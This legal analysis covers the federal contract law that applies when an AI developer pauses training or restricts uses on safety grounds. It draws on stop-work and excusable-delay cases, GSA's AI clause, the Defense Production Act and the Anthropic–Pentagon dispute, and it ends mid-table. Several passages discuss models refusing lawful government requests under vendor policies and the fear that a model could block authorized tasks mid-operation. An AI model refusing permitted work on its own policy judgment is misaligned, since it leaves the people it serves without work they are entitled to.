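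The result changes if the order did not cause the whole delay. Suppose the cloud provider had already planned to shut down the chips for repairs during three of the ten weeks. The developer would have lost those weeks anyway, so the government could argue that the order caused only seven weeks of delay and $2.1 million in costs. The new delivery date would then be 18 November.

The delay can also be longer than the order. If the provider gives the chips to another customer during the pause, the developer might have to wait until the end of May to resume training. The clause covers any extra time that results from the order, so the developer could ask for 13 weeks instead of ten. It would have to show that it could not reasonably have kept the chips.

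### The orders of early 2025

Agencies sent many contractors stop-work orders under the clause in early 2025, when the Trump administration was reviewing federal spending. There appears to be no reliable count of these orders. King & Spalding reported on 24 March 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, which led the cuts, listed about 2,300 terminations. That was the department's own figure, and its cuts included leases and grants as well as contracts.

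The orders often had legal mistakes. Panichelli saw many cases in which agencies cited clauses that the contracts did not contain. Some contracting officers tried to use 52.242-15 in commercial contracts, where it is not a standard term. Agencies also withdrew and reissued some suspensions and terminations, so a contractor's instructions could change from one week to the next.

A developer that receives a faulty order should question it but not ignore it. Forvis Mazars warns that a contractor that keeps working risks nonpayment, termination for default and even a ban from future contracts. A safer response is to ask the contracting officer which clause authorizes the stop and, if the developer pauses, to state in writing that it is doing so at the government's direction and expects an adjustment.

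Panichelli also reports that some agencies told contractors to keep working but not to expect payment for the foreseeable future, even for completed, undisputed work. A developer with a strong claim to an adjustment could still run short of cash.

These orders were about spending, so they are weak evidence of how an agency would describe a dangerous model. But many of the mistakes seem to result from haste, and an agency would probably also be in a hurry during a safety emergency.

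### Termination for convenience

An agency that does not want the work to resume will usually terminate the contract for convenience. It can do this whenever termination is in the government's interest, even if the developer has done nothing wrong. According to Panichelli, nearly all government contracts contain a clause allowing this, and a court may read one into a contract that lacks it. Once the agency has decided to terminate, the guidance forbids it to use a stop-work order instead.

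Under a fixed-price contract, the developer recovers the cost of the work it has done, plus a reasonable profit on that work. It also recovers the cost of settling with its subcontractors and preparing its settlement proposal. It does not recover the profit it expected on the unfinished work, or wider losses such as a missed commercial opportunity. If it would have lost money on the whole contract, it gets no profit and the government reduces the settlement.

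Suppose the agency in the example terminates the contract on 10 May 2027 instead of letting training resume. The settlement might look like this:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Work done before the stop | $14.0 million |
| Profit on that work, at 10 percent | $1.4 million |
| Costs of the ten-week stop | $3.0 million |
| Subcontractor settlements and preparation costs | $0.6 million |
| **Total** | **$19.0 million** |
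| Progress payments already received | –$10.0 million |
| **Still due to the developer** | **$9.0 million** |

If the developer had expected to make $4 million on the whole contract, it would lose $2.6 million of that profit but recover its costs.

Other contracts calculate the termination payment differently. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the allowable costs and part of the fee. Under a commercial contract, it pays a percentage of the price that matches the percentage of work done, plus reasonable charges resulting from the termination. The parties could find it hard to agree on that percentage for a half-trained model. A developer that has used 60 percent of the planned computing may say the work is 60 percent complete, while the agency points out that most of the safety tests have not started. Under 52.249-4, a short clause for some service contracts, the government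 pays only for services provided before the termination. The clause is meant for work with few startup costs and would be a poor choice for a developer with a long computing reservation.

A termination for convenience is difficult to overturn. King & Spalding explains that a contractor alleging bad faith needs clear and convincing evidence that the government intended to injure it. A contractor can also argue that the contracting officer abused their discretion. An agency with a documented safety concern should usually be able to defend its decision, so any dispute is more likely to be about the settlement amount.

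### A shorter deadline for settlement

Developers may soon have much less time to work out that amount. On 23 June 2026 the FAR Council proposed to cut the deadline for a settlement proposal from one year after termination to 90 days. A contractor that needs longer would have to ask within 60 days. According to National Law Review (2026), a contractor that misses the deadline without asking for an extension would have to accept the contracting officer's figure and could not appeal it.

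The FAR Council wants to reduce delays. But Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that contractors would have to supply just as much information as before. They might have to settle with subcontractors too early or submit estimates, and a wrong estimate could expose them to liability under the False Claims Act. The recommended deadline for subcontractors' proposals would fall from six months to 30 days. A cloud provider or testing firm might not have a final bill by then.

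Audits could become less common, because the contracting officer would order them based on risk instead of settlement size. This might speed up payment for a developer with good records.

Mondaq's *Unpacking FAR Case 2026-007* (2026) reports that the new deadlines would apply to both fixed-price and cost-reimbursement contracts. They were not in the earlier model deviations, so agencies that adopted those deviations did not adopt the 90-day limit with them. Comments on the proposed rule closed on 23 July 2026. If the rule becomes final, the deadline will apply through each contract's termination clause. In the example, the developer would have to submit its proposal by 8 August 2027 instead of 10 May 2028, the deadline under the old clause.

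Commercial contracts have no fixed deadline for a settlement proposal, so the change would not directly affect them. But commercial contractors have tended to follow the one-year limit, and Inside Government Contracts expects that the shorter period may influence contracting officers. A developer with a commercial contract should agree on a date with the contracting officer soon after the termination.

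## Whether a developer may stop on its own decision

The standard stop-work clause lets only the contracting officer halt the work, and the FAR has no matching clause for a developer that thinks the work is dangerous. But a pause isn't always a breach. Under a fixed-price contract, the developer mostly chooses its own methods, and few contracts would require it to train a model every day. A developer with twelve weeks to spare can stop for ten and still deliver on time. The developer in the $40 million example has no time to spare, so if it decides on its own to stop on 1 March 2027, it needs a legal right to stop or an excuse for delivering late.

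What the developer is refusing to do also matters. Pausing development leaves a model unfinished, whereas refusing a use means preventing the customer from using a finished model in a particular way, through the company's terms or built-in restrictions. Most of the recent rules and lawsuits are about refusals of use, and only some of them affect a pause in development.

### The duty to keep working

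Paragraph (i) of the FAR's disputes clause, 52.233-1, requires the contractor to "proceed diligently" with the work and comply with the contracting officer's decisions until a dispute is finally resolved. If the developer thinks the contract requires a test for dangerous abilities before training continues, but the contracting officer disagrees and tells it to carry on, the developer must do so and claim any extra cost later. Paragraph (d) of 52.212-4 imposes a similar duty in commercial contracts. An other transaction agreement includes such a duty only if the parties negotiated it.

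Under the basic version of 52.233-1, the duty to keep working covers disputes "arising under" the contract, meaning those for which a contract clause provides a remedy, such as an equitable adjustment. A claim that the government broke the contract may not be covered. Alternate I, a variant, extends the duty to disputes "relating to" the contract, which include claims of breach. The Defense Department uses Alternate I for major weapon systems and where the contracting officer decides that continued work is vital to national security. A military AI contract could easily contain it, so the developer should check which version it signed.

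Tribunals recognize some exceptions to the duty:

- **Serious breach by the government.** If the government fails to pay, or seriously obstructs the work, the contractor may be entitled to stop. Alternate I makes this harder to rely on.
- **Impossibility.** A contractor need not do what nobody could do, or what would be commercially senseless for anyone. Extra expense is rarely enough.
- **No workable instructions.** If the specifications are defective and the government won't clarify them, the contractor may have no way to proceed.
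- **Illegality.** A contract can't oblige a company to break the law.

An AI danger doesn't fit easily into any of these. The developer can still carry out a risky training run, an alarming test result alone doesn't put the government in breach, and in most cases no law would forbid the next stage of training. The developer's best argument may be that the contract itself requires safe work, for example through a testing requirement in the specifications, so stopping to test would be part of performance. That argument depends on the contract's wording, and it is weaker if the contracting officer has already rejected it.

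### Contractors who stopped work

Few published decisions appear to involve federal contractors that stopped work solely because it was dangerous, and none seems to involve AI. Two older cases give some guidance.

In *Malone v. United States* (1988), a painting contractor repeatedly asked what standard of workmanship the government would accept. The contracting officer was evasive and let the work continue, and the government later rejected much of it. The contractor stopped, and the government terminated the contract for default. The Federal Circuit held that the government had seriously breached its duty to cooperate and that this breach justified the contractor in stopping work. The default termination became a termination for convenience.

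A developer might use *Malone* if it reported a dangerous test result, asked how to proceed and got evasive answers for weeks while the contracting officer let it keep spending. The case helps much less if the contracting officer promptly reads the report and clearly tells the developer to continue, because the government has then answered the question, even if the developer thinks the decision is reckless.

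In *Gateway Coal Co. v. United Mine Workers* (1974), miners refused to work under foremen who had falsified records of the airflow in the mine. Federal labor law protects workers who stop because of abnormally dangerous conditions, but the Supreme Court held that the union needed objective evidence of the danger, not just an honest belief. No equivalent statute protects a company that stops training a model, so the case does not give developers a right to pause. It does suggest that a judge might look for objective evidence behind a developer's fears, in which case reproducible test results or an outside evaluator's report should count for more than a vote of worried engineers.

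If the contracting officer refuses to order or agree to a pause, the developer may still be able to postpone the risky training run by working on the user interface or documentation first. This is legitimate if the contract does not fix the sequence of work and the developer can still meet its dates. It allows more time for tests, though perhaps only a few weeks. If the developer runs out of other work and stops anyway, it risks termination for default unless the delay is excusable.

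### When the vendor's license allows a suspension

A company that sells access to an existing model often reserves the right to suspend the service. OpenAI's terms for sales through GSA's purchasing schedule include suspension rights. But a federal customer does not simply accept the vendor's terms.

GSA's *Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2023) (clause 552.212-4) replaces parts of the FAR's commercial terms in GSA contracts. Paragraph (w) adds a term to every commercial supplier agreement, such as a software license or terms of service. The term prohibits the vendor from revoking, terminating or suspending the government's rights on its own, "except as allowed by this contract". A vendor that thinks the agency has broken the agreement must make a claim under the Contract Disputes Act and keep performing in the meantime.

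OpenAI could argue that a suspension right in its terms falls within the phrase "except as allowed by this contract", because paragraph (w) also makes the supplier agreement part of the government contract. The agency could reply that this reading would defeat the purpose of the paragraph, which overrides any conflicting supplier term. The agency seems to have the better argument, at least where the vendor suspends service because it believes the customer broke its terms. A negotiated addendum with a specific right to suspend after a safety finding would be much stronger than a general term in a standard license.

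After award, the vendor may make only minor changes to its policy on its own. Any new term that changes the government's rights or lowers the overall level of service needs a modification signed by both sides. If the vendor updates the policy on its website six months into the contract to ban some use, the ban does not bind the agency.

The license can still affect how a delay is treated, because GSA's version, like the FAR's, ranks it above the ordinary paragraphs on excusable delay and termination. For instance, a license term on maintenance outages might help a vendor whose service was briefly unavailable.

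GSA adopted this approach in 2018 partly so that contracting officers would not have to negotiate the same objectionable license terms each time. The Environmental Protection Agency described the same problem in its own rule, saying that the FAR's order of precedence was unclear and could let a supplier agreement override the terms of a federal contract.

The paragraph letter has probably changed. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) gave GSA staff a new version to use from 19 October 2026. It lists changes to paragraphs (g), (r), (s) and (v) of the FAR clause, but no paragraph (w). The memo also tells contracting officers to include 552.232-78, a stand-alone clause on supplier agreements, in all GSA solicitations and contracts. The earlier text of that clause, in GSA's *Commercial Supplier Agreements–Unenforceable Clauses*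 (2018), introduces the same kind of mandatory wording. Developers should therefore search for "commercial supplier agreement" rather than rely on the letter.

These rules concern rights the government already has. If an agency is using one version of a model while the developer trains the next, switching off the first version would be a suspension, but halting the training would not, because the agency has no license yet to a model that doesn't exist. The delivery date and the duty to proceed would still apply to the training.

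### GSA's AI clause

On 6 March 2026, GSA released an AI-specific draft clause, 552.239-7001. Letson, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) warned contractors in *GSA's Proposed AI Clause* that the clause would impose substantial and wide-ranging obligations.

GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable license to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The system could not have refused to produce outputs or carry out analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". For example, a company policy against surveillance work could not have justified refusing lawful surveillance work.

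The draft's ban on refusals did not require the vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights. If a model had learned during training to decline certain requests, the vendor could have argued that it had no duty to remove that behavior. A filter that the vendor ran outside the model would have been harder to defend. The draft left unclear how the ban would apply when both the model and a filter caused a refusal, or when the vendor had trained the model to follow the vendor's own policy.

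The draft would not have prevented a developer from pausing training, because its ban covered systems that could already produce outputs. The draft did cover some development work, since it gave the government ownership of models customized for it, but it set no deadline for finishing them. Any deadline would come from the rest of the contract.

GSA revised the draft on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new license covered only the contract's purposes and scope of work and the model's commercially available features. A vendor could argue that an agency buying the commercial version accepts that version's usual restrictions as part of the product. The comparison does not discuss the ban on refusals, so the narrower license alone doesn't settle whether a vendor's policy could prevail.

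In *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA said it was consulting again because the issue was complex and it wanted to hear from stakeholders before acting. The revised draft also carried out White House guidance telling agencies to buy models free of ideological bias.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that the clause departed from commercial practice and did not make clear when it applied. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026) welcomed the narrower license but wanted a phased start and changes to duties that developers of open-weight models could not meet. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia raised concerns about the possible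 exclusion of open-source AI and about the "unbiased AI principles". These industry complaints were mostly about data, ownership and compliance costs, and a right to pause unsafe development was not prominent among them.

GSA issued the final text on 28 September as a class deviation. It has applied to new GSA solicitations since 19 October, as MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* explains, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. It is therefore in use in December 2026, though formal rulemaking has yet to follow. Will (2026) found in *‘Hallelujah’* that some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

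The final clause still overrides conflicting vendor policies and commercial terms, although Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that it supplements the GSA and FAR commercial terms without replacing them. It applies when the government buys a system in which a language model is a material feature, and when government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes it as a clause about delivering AI models. A developer should still check the clause in its own contract for any sentence on refusals, because contracting officers can negotiate order-specific terms and GSA may revise the text again.

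Only the government has the power to suspend. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes the government's right to suspend use of the model "at any time". The June draft had tied suspension to performance problems. The agency could therefore turn off a finished model on safety grounds, but this right covers only use. To order a halt to training, the agency would still need a stop-work clause or an agreement.

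A developer that changes a model for safety reasons may have to report it. The clause requires notice within seven days of certain material changes, including those that weaken safety guardrails or degrade performance. If a developer finds a dangerous ability and makes the model refuse a whole category of requests, the agency could well call that degraded performance. The notice would not itself make the change a breach, but it would start a discussion about whether it was one.

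| Provision | Does it restrict refusing a use? | Does it restrict pausing development? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to proceed (52.233-1) | Yes, if the contract requires the developer to support that use | Yes, during a dispute |
| Supplier-agreement rule (552.212-4) | Yes, if the vendor suspends the government's rights | Only if the pause also cuts off a version the agency already uses |
| March draft of GSA's AI clause | Yes, if the refusal rests on the vendor's discretionary policies | No |
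| Final version of GSA's AI clause | It overrides conflicting vendor policies | Probably not, because it concerns delivered systems |

Some developers have promised in public safety policies to pause if a model crosses a set danger threshold. Unless the contract incorporates that promise, the agency can still insist on the delivery date.

### Rated orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to put national defense orders ahead of other work. Under Commerce Department rules, these are called rated orders. DX-rated orders come before DO-rated orders, and both come before unrated ones. Ratings are routine in defense purchasing, so a developer may find one on an ordinary military contract. Congress has to renew the priority powers periodically, so a developer should confirm that they were in force when it received the order.

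A company must generally accept a rated order for something it normally supplies. It has 15 working days to respond to a DO order and 10 for a DX order, with shorter limits in some emergencies. If it can't meet the requested date, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It may reject an order if it doesn't supply the item, or if the customer won't accept its regular terms of sale or payment.

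If the government ordered a model without its usual safeguards, an AI developer might invoke these grounds for rejection by arguing that it does not sell that product. It might also argue that its usage policy is one of its regular terms of sale. The government would probably reply that it wants the same model and that a restriction on lawful use is not the kind of term the rule protects. No court appears to have decided the point.

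The best time for a developer to raise a safety concern about the schedule is when it accepts the contract. If it expects to need ten weeks of tests late in training, it can include them in the earliest delivery date it offers. After accepting, it must notify the customer immediately if it will be late, explain why and give a new date, whether the cause is a chip shortage or a voluntary safety pause. Giving notice doesn't excuse the delay under the contract, but failing to give it could be a second violation. Willfully breaking the rules is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both.

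The rating also affects what a developer can do during a pause. A developer may be able to rent its idle chips to a commercial customer. But if the rated work is ready to resume and needs those chips, the developer normally has to put that work first, even if doing so harms the commercial customer.

Section 707 of the Act protects the developer from the commercial customer's claim, because a company is not liable for damages that result directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the Act. This kind of protection helped McDonnell Douglas after it delivered about 90 jets late to Eastern Air Lines during the Vietnam War. A jury awarded the airline about $24.5 million, but the Fifth Circuit overturned the award in 1976. The government had asked the manufacturer, often informally, to give military orders priority, and the court held that delays from doing so could be excused.

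In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), two chemical companies asked the government to reimburse them for settling lawsuits over Agent Orange, a herbicide they had made for the military. The Supreme Court held that section 707 gives a defense against liability but does not entitle a company to reimbursement. Section 707 also would not protect a developer that paused a rated order on its own decision, because the delay would come from failing to follow the order.

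### The Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about uses of a finished model, but it shows how much pressure the government can apply outside the contract. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's court filing, the Pentagon began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025, the Pentagon insisted on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

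Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. The Pentagon worried about the reliability of the supplier, because a model might stop working in the middle of an operation if the company's restrictions could block a lawful request. The department also said that it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement. It held that the law already set the necessary limits and that a supplier should not add its own.

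In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to accept the department's terms. The department threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company, or to designate it a supply-chain risk. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated Anthropic as a danger to it. Those two views could be compatible, since a department can depend heavily on a supplier it doesn't trust. But the measures would have opposite effects, because the Act would keep Claude in military use and the designation would remove it.

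The department chose the designation and on 4 March sent notices under two statutes, 41 U.S.C. 4713 and 10 U.S.C. 3252, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Defense contractors had to certify that they were not using Anthropic's models in military work (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*). The designation went much further than a termination for convenience, which would have ended only Anthropic's own agreement and paid it for the work it had done. The designation also cut the company off from sales to other companies for defense projects.

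In the spring, a California court barred the government from enforcing a broader ban on Claude, but the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The Washington judges considered the harm to Anthropic mainly financial and gave more weight to military purchasing during an active conflict.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under section 3252 and found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. She also found that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic and had no articulable basis to believe it would sabotage its model, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, Formosa Deportiva's repost of an ABC News report.

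On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority relied on Anthropic's acknowledgment that it builds restrictions into Claude. In the opinion, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to prevent national security tasks the department considered authorized. The judges accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but held that the statute depended on what it did, not why. They had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions, because section 4713 did not require a bad motive.

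Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva reports her view that the statute does not cover a company that openly and honestly enforces its own limits. If a developer disclosed a safety policy before signing, its openness would be strong evidence under Henderson's reading that it was not a threat, but the disclosure could help to prove the risk under the majority's.

The ruling leaves Claude available to civilian agencies, and it is not final. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive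 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court appears not to have decided on the request by early December.

It is unclear how far the majority's reasoning would extend to a pause in development. The statute covers manipulation of a product's design and production as well as its operation, and the majority read "manipulate" broadly, to include arranging or controlling something. An agency might therefore argue that a developer is a supply-chain risk if it halts training to force a change in the contract. But a half-trained model that nobody relies on can't fail during a military operation, so the central fear in the Anthropic case would be much weaker. A developer that reports its test results, keeps the existing version running and offers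 a restart date would also look less like a company trying to control its customer.

### What OpenAI agreed

OpenAI agreed to work on the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February 2026, as the department's talks with Anthropic collapsed. Its published account describes a different approach to some of the same concerns. The agreement allows all lawful uses, but OpenAI listed three things its technology would not do: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and making high-stakes automated decisions. It said the contract tied the first two limits to existing laws and policies, so that later changes to them would not loosen the limits. A few days later, the two sides added more explicit wording on domestic surveillance.

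OpenAI also said that it would run the models in the cloud, keep full discretion over its safety stack (the filters and other controls around a model), and not supply a version without safety training. If OpenAI describes these terms accurately, it can change what a finished model refuses without first winning a dispute over its usage policy. The department could still object that a particular refusal blocked a lawful use, and the public can't check how the contract resolves that conflict because the government redacted much of it.

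OpenAI said that it could terminate the agreement if the government violated the terms. But a new model could turn out to be far more dangerous than either side expected while the government complied with every term, and OpenAI would then have no breach to rely on. Its control over the safety stack might let it restrict the model already in use. To stop training the next one, it would need another term, such as a milestone that is not due until the model passes a safety test.

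## Whether a safety reason excuses the delay

A developer that stops work without the right to do so can still avoid default if the delay is excusable. The standard clauses don't list safety among their examples of excuses, so the developer would have to show that its reason meets the general test. Decided cases suggest this will be hard when the danger comes from the developer's own model and easier when it comes from outside.

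### What the developer has to prove

Once the government shows that the developer missed the delivery date, the developer has to prove its excuse. It must establish that:

- the cause was beyond its control
- it was not at fault or negligent
- the cause actually made the work late
- the delay lasted a specific number of days

Seyfarth's *COVID-19’s Impact on the Government Construction Contractor’s Performance* (2020) quotes a similar test from a 1995 board decision, *Asa L. Shipman's Sons*. That test also requires the contractor to take every reasonable precaution against foreseeable causes of delay and to minimize their effect.

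The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Default (Fixed-Price Supply and Service)* (1984), clause 52.249-8, gives nine examples of possible excuses: acts of God or of the public enemy, acts of the government, fires, floods, epidemics, quarantine restrictions, strikes, freight embargoes and unusually severe weather. Because these are only examples, a safety reason could also qualify. The developer must prove the rest of the test even for a listed event.

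The test varies with the type of contract:

| Contract | Must the cause be unforeseeable? | What if a subcontractor caused the delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-price supply, service or research (52.249-8 and 52.249-9) | The clause does not require it | Both companies must be blameless, and no other source could have met the schedule |
| Cost-reimbursement (52.249-14) | The clause does not require it | Both must be blameless. The developer loses the excuse if another source existed and it ignored a written order to use it |
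| Commercial (52.212-4) | The clause does not require it | The clause is silent, but courts require the subcontractor's failure to be excusable too |
| Fixed-price construction (52.249-10) | Yes | The cause must be unforeseeable, and both must be blameless |

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's construction clause, which excuses delays from "unforeseeable causes", could apply to a company building an AI data center. In *United States v. Brooks-Callaway Co.* (1943), a levee builder blamed high water for its delay. The Supreme Court held that a flood excused the builder only if it was unforeseeable, even though the contract listed floods among the excusable causes.

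A contract to train a model usually doesn't require the cause of a delay to be unforeseeable. Foreseeability can still weaken the company's excuse, because ignoring a foreseeable danger may be negligent. AI companies have warned about dangerous abilities for years, so a developer that left no time in its schedule for safety tests could look careless.

The commercial clause requires a cause beyond the developer's "reasonable control", while the others use only "control". A developer could argue that a pause was beyond its reasonable control because no reasonable company would have continued. That reading is sensible, but no tribunal appears to have applied it to a voluntary safety pause, and contractors lost four of the main cases below under this wording.

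The FAR overhaul has not changed the commercial test. The Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 12 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026) keeps the same standard and examples. It also lets an agency tailor the paragraph on excusable delay to match customary commercial practice, so a contract could differ from the standard text. The Pentagon has used the revised commercial rules since 1 February 2026 under its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* (2026). *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* reports that the council is considering new clause numbers beginning with 52.4, so a developer should search for a clause's title as well as its number.

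### What the epidemic cases require

Contractors often lose these disputes because they can't connect a real emergency to their own lateness. In *Ace Electronics* (1967), a contractor blamed a flu epidemic for its delay. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals held that the epidemic could excuse the delay only if the contractor showed that the flu had contributed materially to it, and for how long. The contractor still escaped the default termination because the government had encouraged it to keep working after the deadline.

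The COVID-19 pandemic produced a similar dispute over medical gloves. The Department of Veterans Affairs ordered gloves from four companies in 2021 and terminated all four contracts within months. Three of the companies blamed the pandemic and its effects on suppliers and shipping. The Federal Circuit upheld the terminations in *Servant Health, LLC v. United States* (Cunningham, 2024), a nonprecedential opinion that does not bind later courts.

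One glove company blamed the blockage of the Suez Canal, but its shipping papers contained only domestic information. Another relied on a supplier's letter about the state of the market. The judges were willing to assume that pandemic delays could be excusable, but still found that the companies had too little evidence.

A letter from an AI developer stating that "safety concerns required a pause" would have the same weakness as the glove supplier's letter. The developer would need records showing which test produced the alarming result, why training could not continue, who decided to stop and what the engineers were doing each week. It would also need a schedule from before the pause to show that it would otherwise have finished on time.

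Staff shortages are hard to use as an excuse too. According to Seyfarth, a contractor has to show that nobody else could do the missing employees' work. If engineers refuse to continue an alarming training run, the developer might point out that strikes are on the list of excusable causes. But a walkout that management welcomed or could easily have settled would look much more like the company's own decision.

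### Work in dangerous places

*Terraseis Trading Limited* (2015) is one of the closest analogies for a company that stops work because it fears harm. In 2012, Terraseis agreed to collect seismic data in Afghanistan under a commercial contract worth an estimated $9 million. The contract made the company responsible for security and for the risks of working in dangerous conditions. Terraseis had estimated it needed 200 Afghan guards but started field work with 100.

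Attackers fired on the crew in October and November. On 15 November a roadside bomb killed a driver, and Terraseis suspended field operations on or about the next day. It missed its delivery date of 9 March 2013, and the government terminated the contract a week later.

The Armed Services Board upheld the termination. McIlmail, in *Terraseis Trading Limited*, gave several reasons why the attacks did not excuse the company:

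- The contract assigned it the security risk.
- It had hired the Afghan government to provide guards, so it was responsible for that government's failure as a subcontractor.
- It met the same threat it had planned for when it signed.
- The crew had worked for 11 days before the first attack and on some days afterwards, so the work was not impossible.
- The Afghan government's actions were not "acts of the Government", because the contract used that term for the United States.

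The delay also had a cause unrelated to the attacks. A supplier had seized Terraseis's equipment in a payment dispute and apparently still had it on the delivery date. So even if the attacks were a valid excuse, the delay might not have been excused.

The board suggested that foreseeability might not matter under the commercial clause, which omits the word, but it found the danger foreseeable anyway. The government could use the same reasoning against an AI developer whose proposal described the dangers of a new model and promised to manage them. The developer could reply that its contract has no clause accepting those risks. It could also point out that Terraseis was protecting its own crew, whereas a dangerous model might harm people who never agreed to any risk. The board had no reason to consider that kind of danger.

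*Ryll International, LLC v. Department of Transportation* (Steel, 2011) concerned a contract for about $1.1 million to crush gravel in a remote Alaskan national park by 31 October 2007. Ryll bid without visiting the site, lost or rejected several suppliers and didn't start crushing until 1 October. Then the backhoe broke down and it rained. A park manager told the subcontractor that staying would only make a bigger mess, but warned that he had no authority to tell the subcontractor what to do. The subcontractor went home, and the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals upheld the termination. An AI developer should be cautious about relying on an agency engineer's agreement that a pause sounds wise, since the engineer may also lack the authority to order one.

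A third contractor did get more time. In 2013, the State Department hired Pernix Serka, a joint venture, to build a rainwater system in Sierra Leone for a fixed price. When Ebola reached the country, the contractor asked whether it should stop work. The department refused to give directions and, according to Crowell & Moring's *Federal Circuit Affirms Board Decision on Pandemic-Related Claim*, told the contractor to make its own business decisions. Pernix Serka sent its workers home and later returned with a medical facility on site.

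The department extended the schedule but refused to pay $1.25 million in added costs, according to ConstructionRisk's *Government Contractor Entitled to Time Extension But Not Costs Caused by Pandemic* (2020). Arnold & Porter's *Federal Circuit Affirms Ebola Cost Recovery Case* (2021) reports that the contract limited the remedy for excusable delay to "time, not money". The Civilian Board agreed with the department, and the Federal Circuit affirmed. In the board's view, a contractor working for a firm fixed price bears unexpected costs that the government did not cause, according to PubKGroup's *Contractor Unable to Recover Costs Caused by Ebola Virus Epidemic*.

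This case is somewhat encouraging for AI developers, because the contractor chose to stop for safety reasons and still got more time. But Ebola came from outside the project, and epidemics were on the list of excusable causes. The department also granted the extension itself, so the board never had to decide whether the contractor was entitled to it.

### When a supplier causes the delay

The flu vaccine dispute in *General Injectables* resembles a safety pause even more closely. In April 2004, General Injectables, a distributor, agreed to supply the Pentagon with vaccine made by Chiron in Liverpool. Delivery depended on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) releasing the vaccine. In late August, Chiron found bacteria in some lots, told the FDA and promised not to release any more without approval. British authorities suspended Chiron's license on 5 October, and ten days later the FDA banned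 further imports. The Pentagon terminated the distributor's contract in November.

Bryson (2008), writing for the Federal Circuit in *General Injectables & Vaccines, Inc. v. Gates*, rejected the distributor's argument that the government's own actions had prevented delivery. Regulators had acted because the vaccine was contaminated, so the underlying cause was a failure to make an acceptable product. The distributor was responsible for its supplier, Chiron, and had no evidence that Chiron was blameless. The delivery condition didn't help the distributor either, because the missing FDA approval resulted from the same failure.

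General Injectables asked for a rehearing, pointing out that the commercial clause does not mention subcontractors. In the opinion denying the request, Bryson wrote that the distributor's reading would put a company that bought its goods in a better position than one that made them. Bryson also quoted a 1916 decision against Carnegie Steel, in which the Supreme Court described a promise to deliver goods as essentially a promise "to procure or make them".

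Chiron behaved responsibly when it held the vaccine back, but that did not excuse the late delivery. An AI developer that finds and reports a dangerous ability in its model could be in the same position. It might argue that its case is different because the vaccine failed the required standard, whereas its half-trained model met every term in the contract and was dangerous in a way the contract did not mention.

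Under the fixed-price clause, a developer can still lose its excuse for a subcontractor's delay when neither was at fault, if the developer could have bought the same thing elsewhere in time to meet the schedule. The cost-reimbursement clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Excusable Delays* (1984), clause 52.249-14, is more lenient. Under it, another source defeats the excuse only if the contracting officer ordered the developer in writing to use that source and the developer did not reasonably comply.

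### Five reasons for stopping

The table rates how likely each of five common reasons for a safety pause is to excuse the delay. The ratings are informed guesses based on the clauses and these cases, since no tribunal has ruled on any of the five in an AI contract.

| Reason for the pause | Beyond the developer's control? | Without its fault? | Did it cause the delay? | Which days count? | Strength |
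|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator or court forbids the work | Yes, if the ban is general | Yes, unless its own conduct led to the ban | Yes, if no lawful work could keep the project on schedule | The ban and a reasonable restart | Strong for a general federal ban; weak if the developer's own faulty model led to it |
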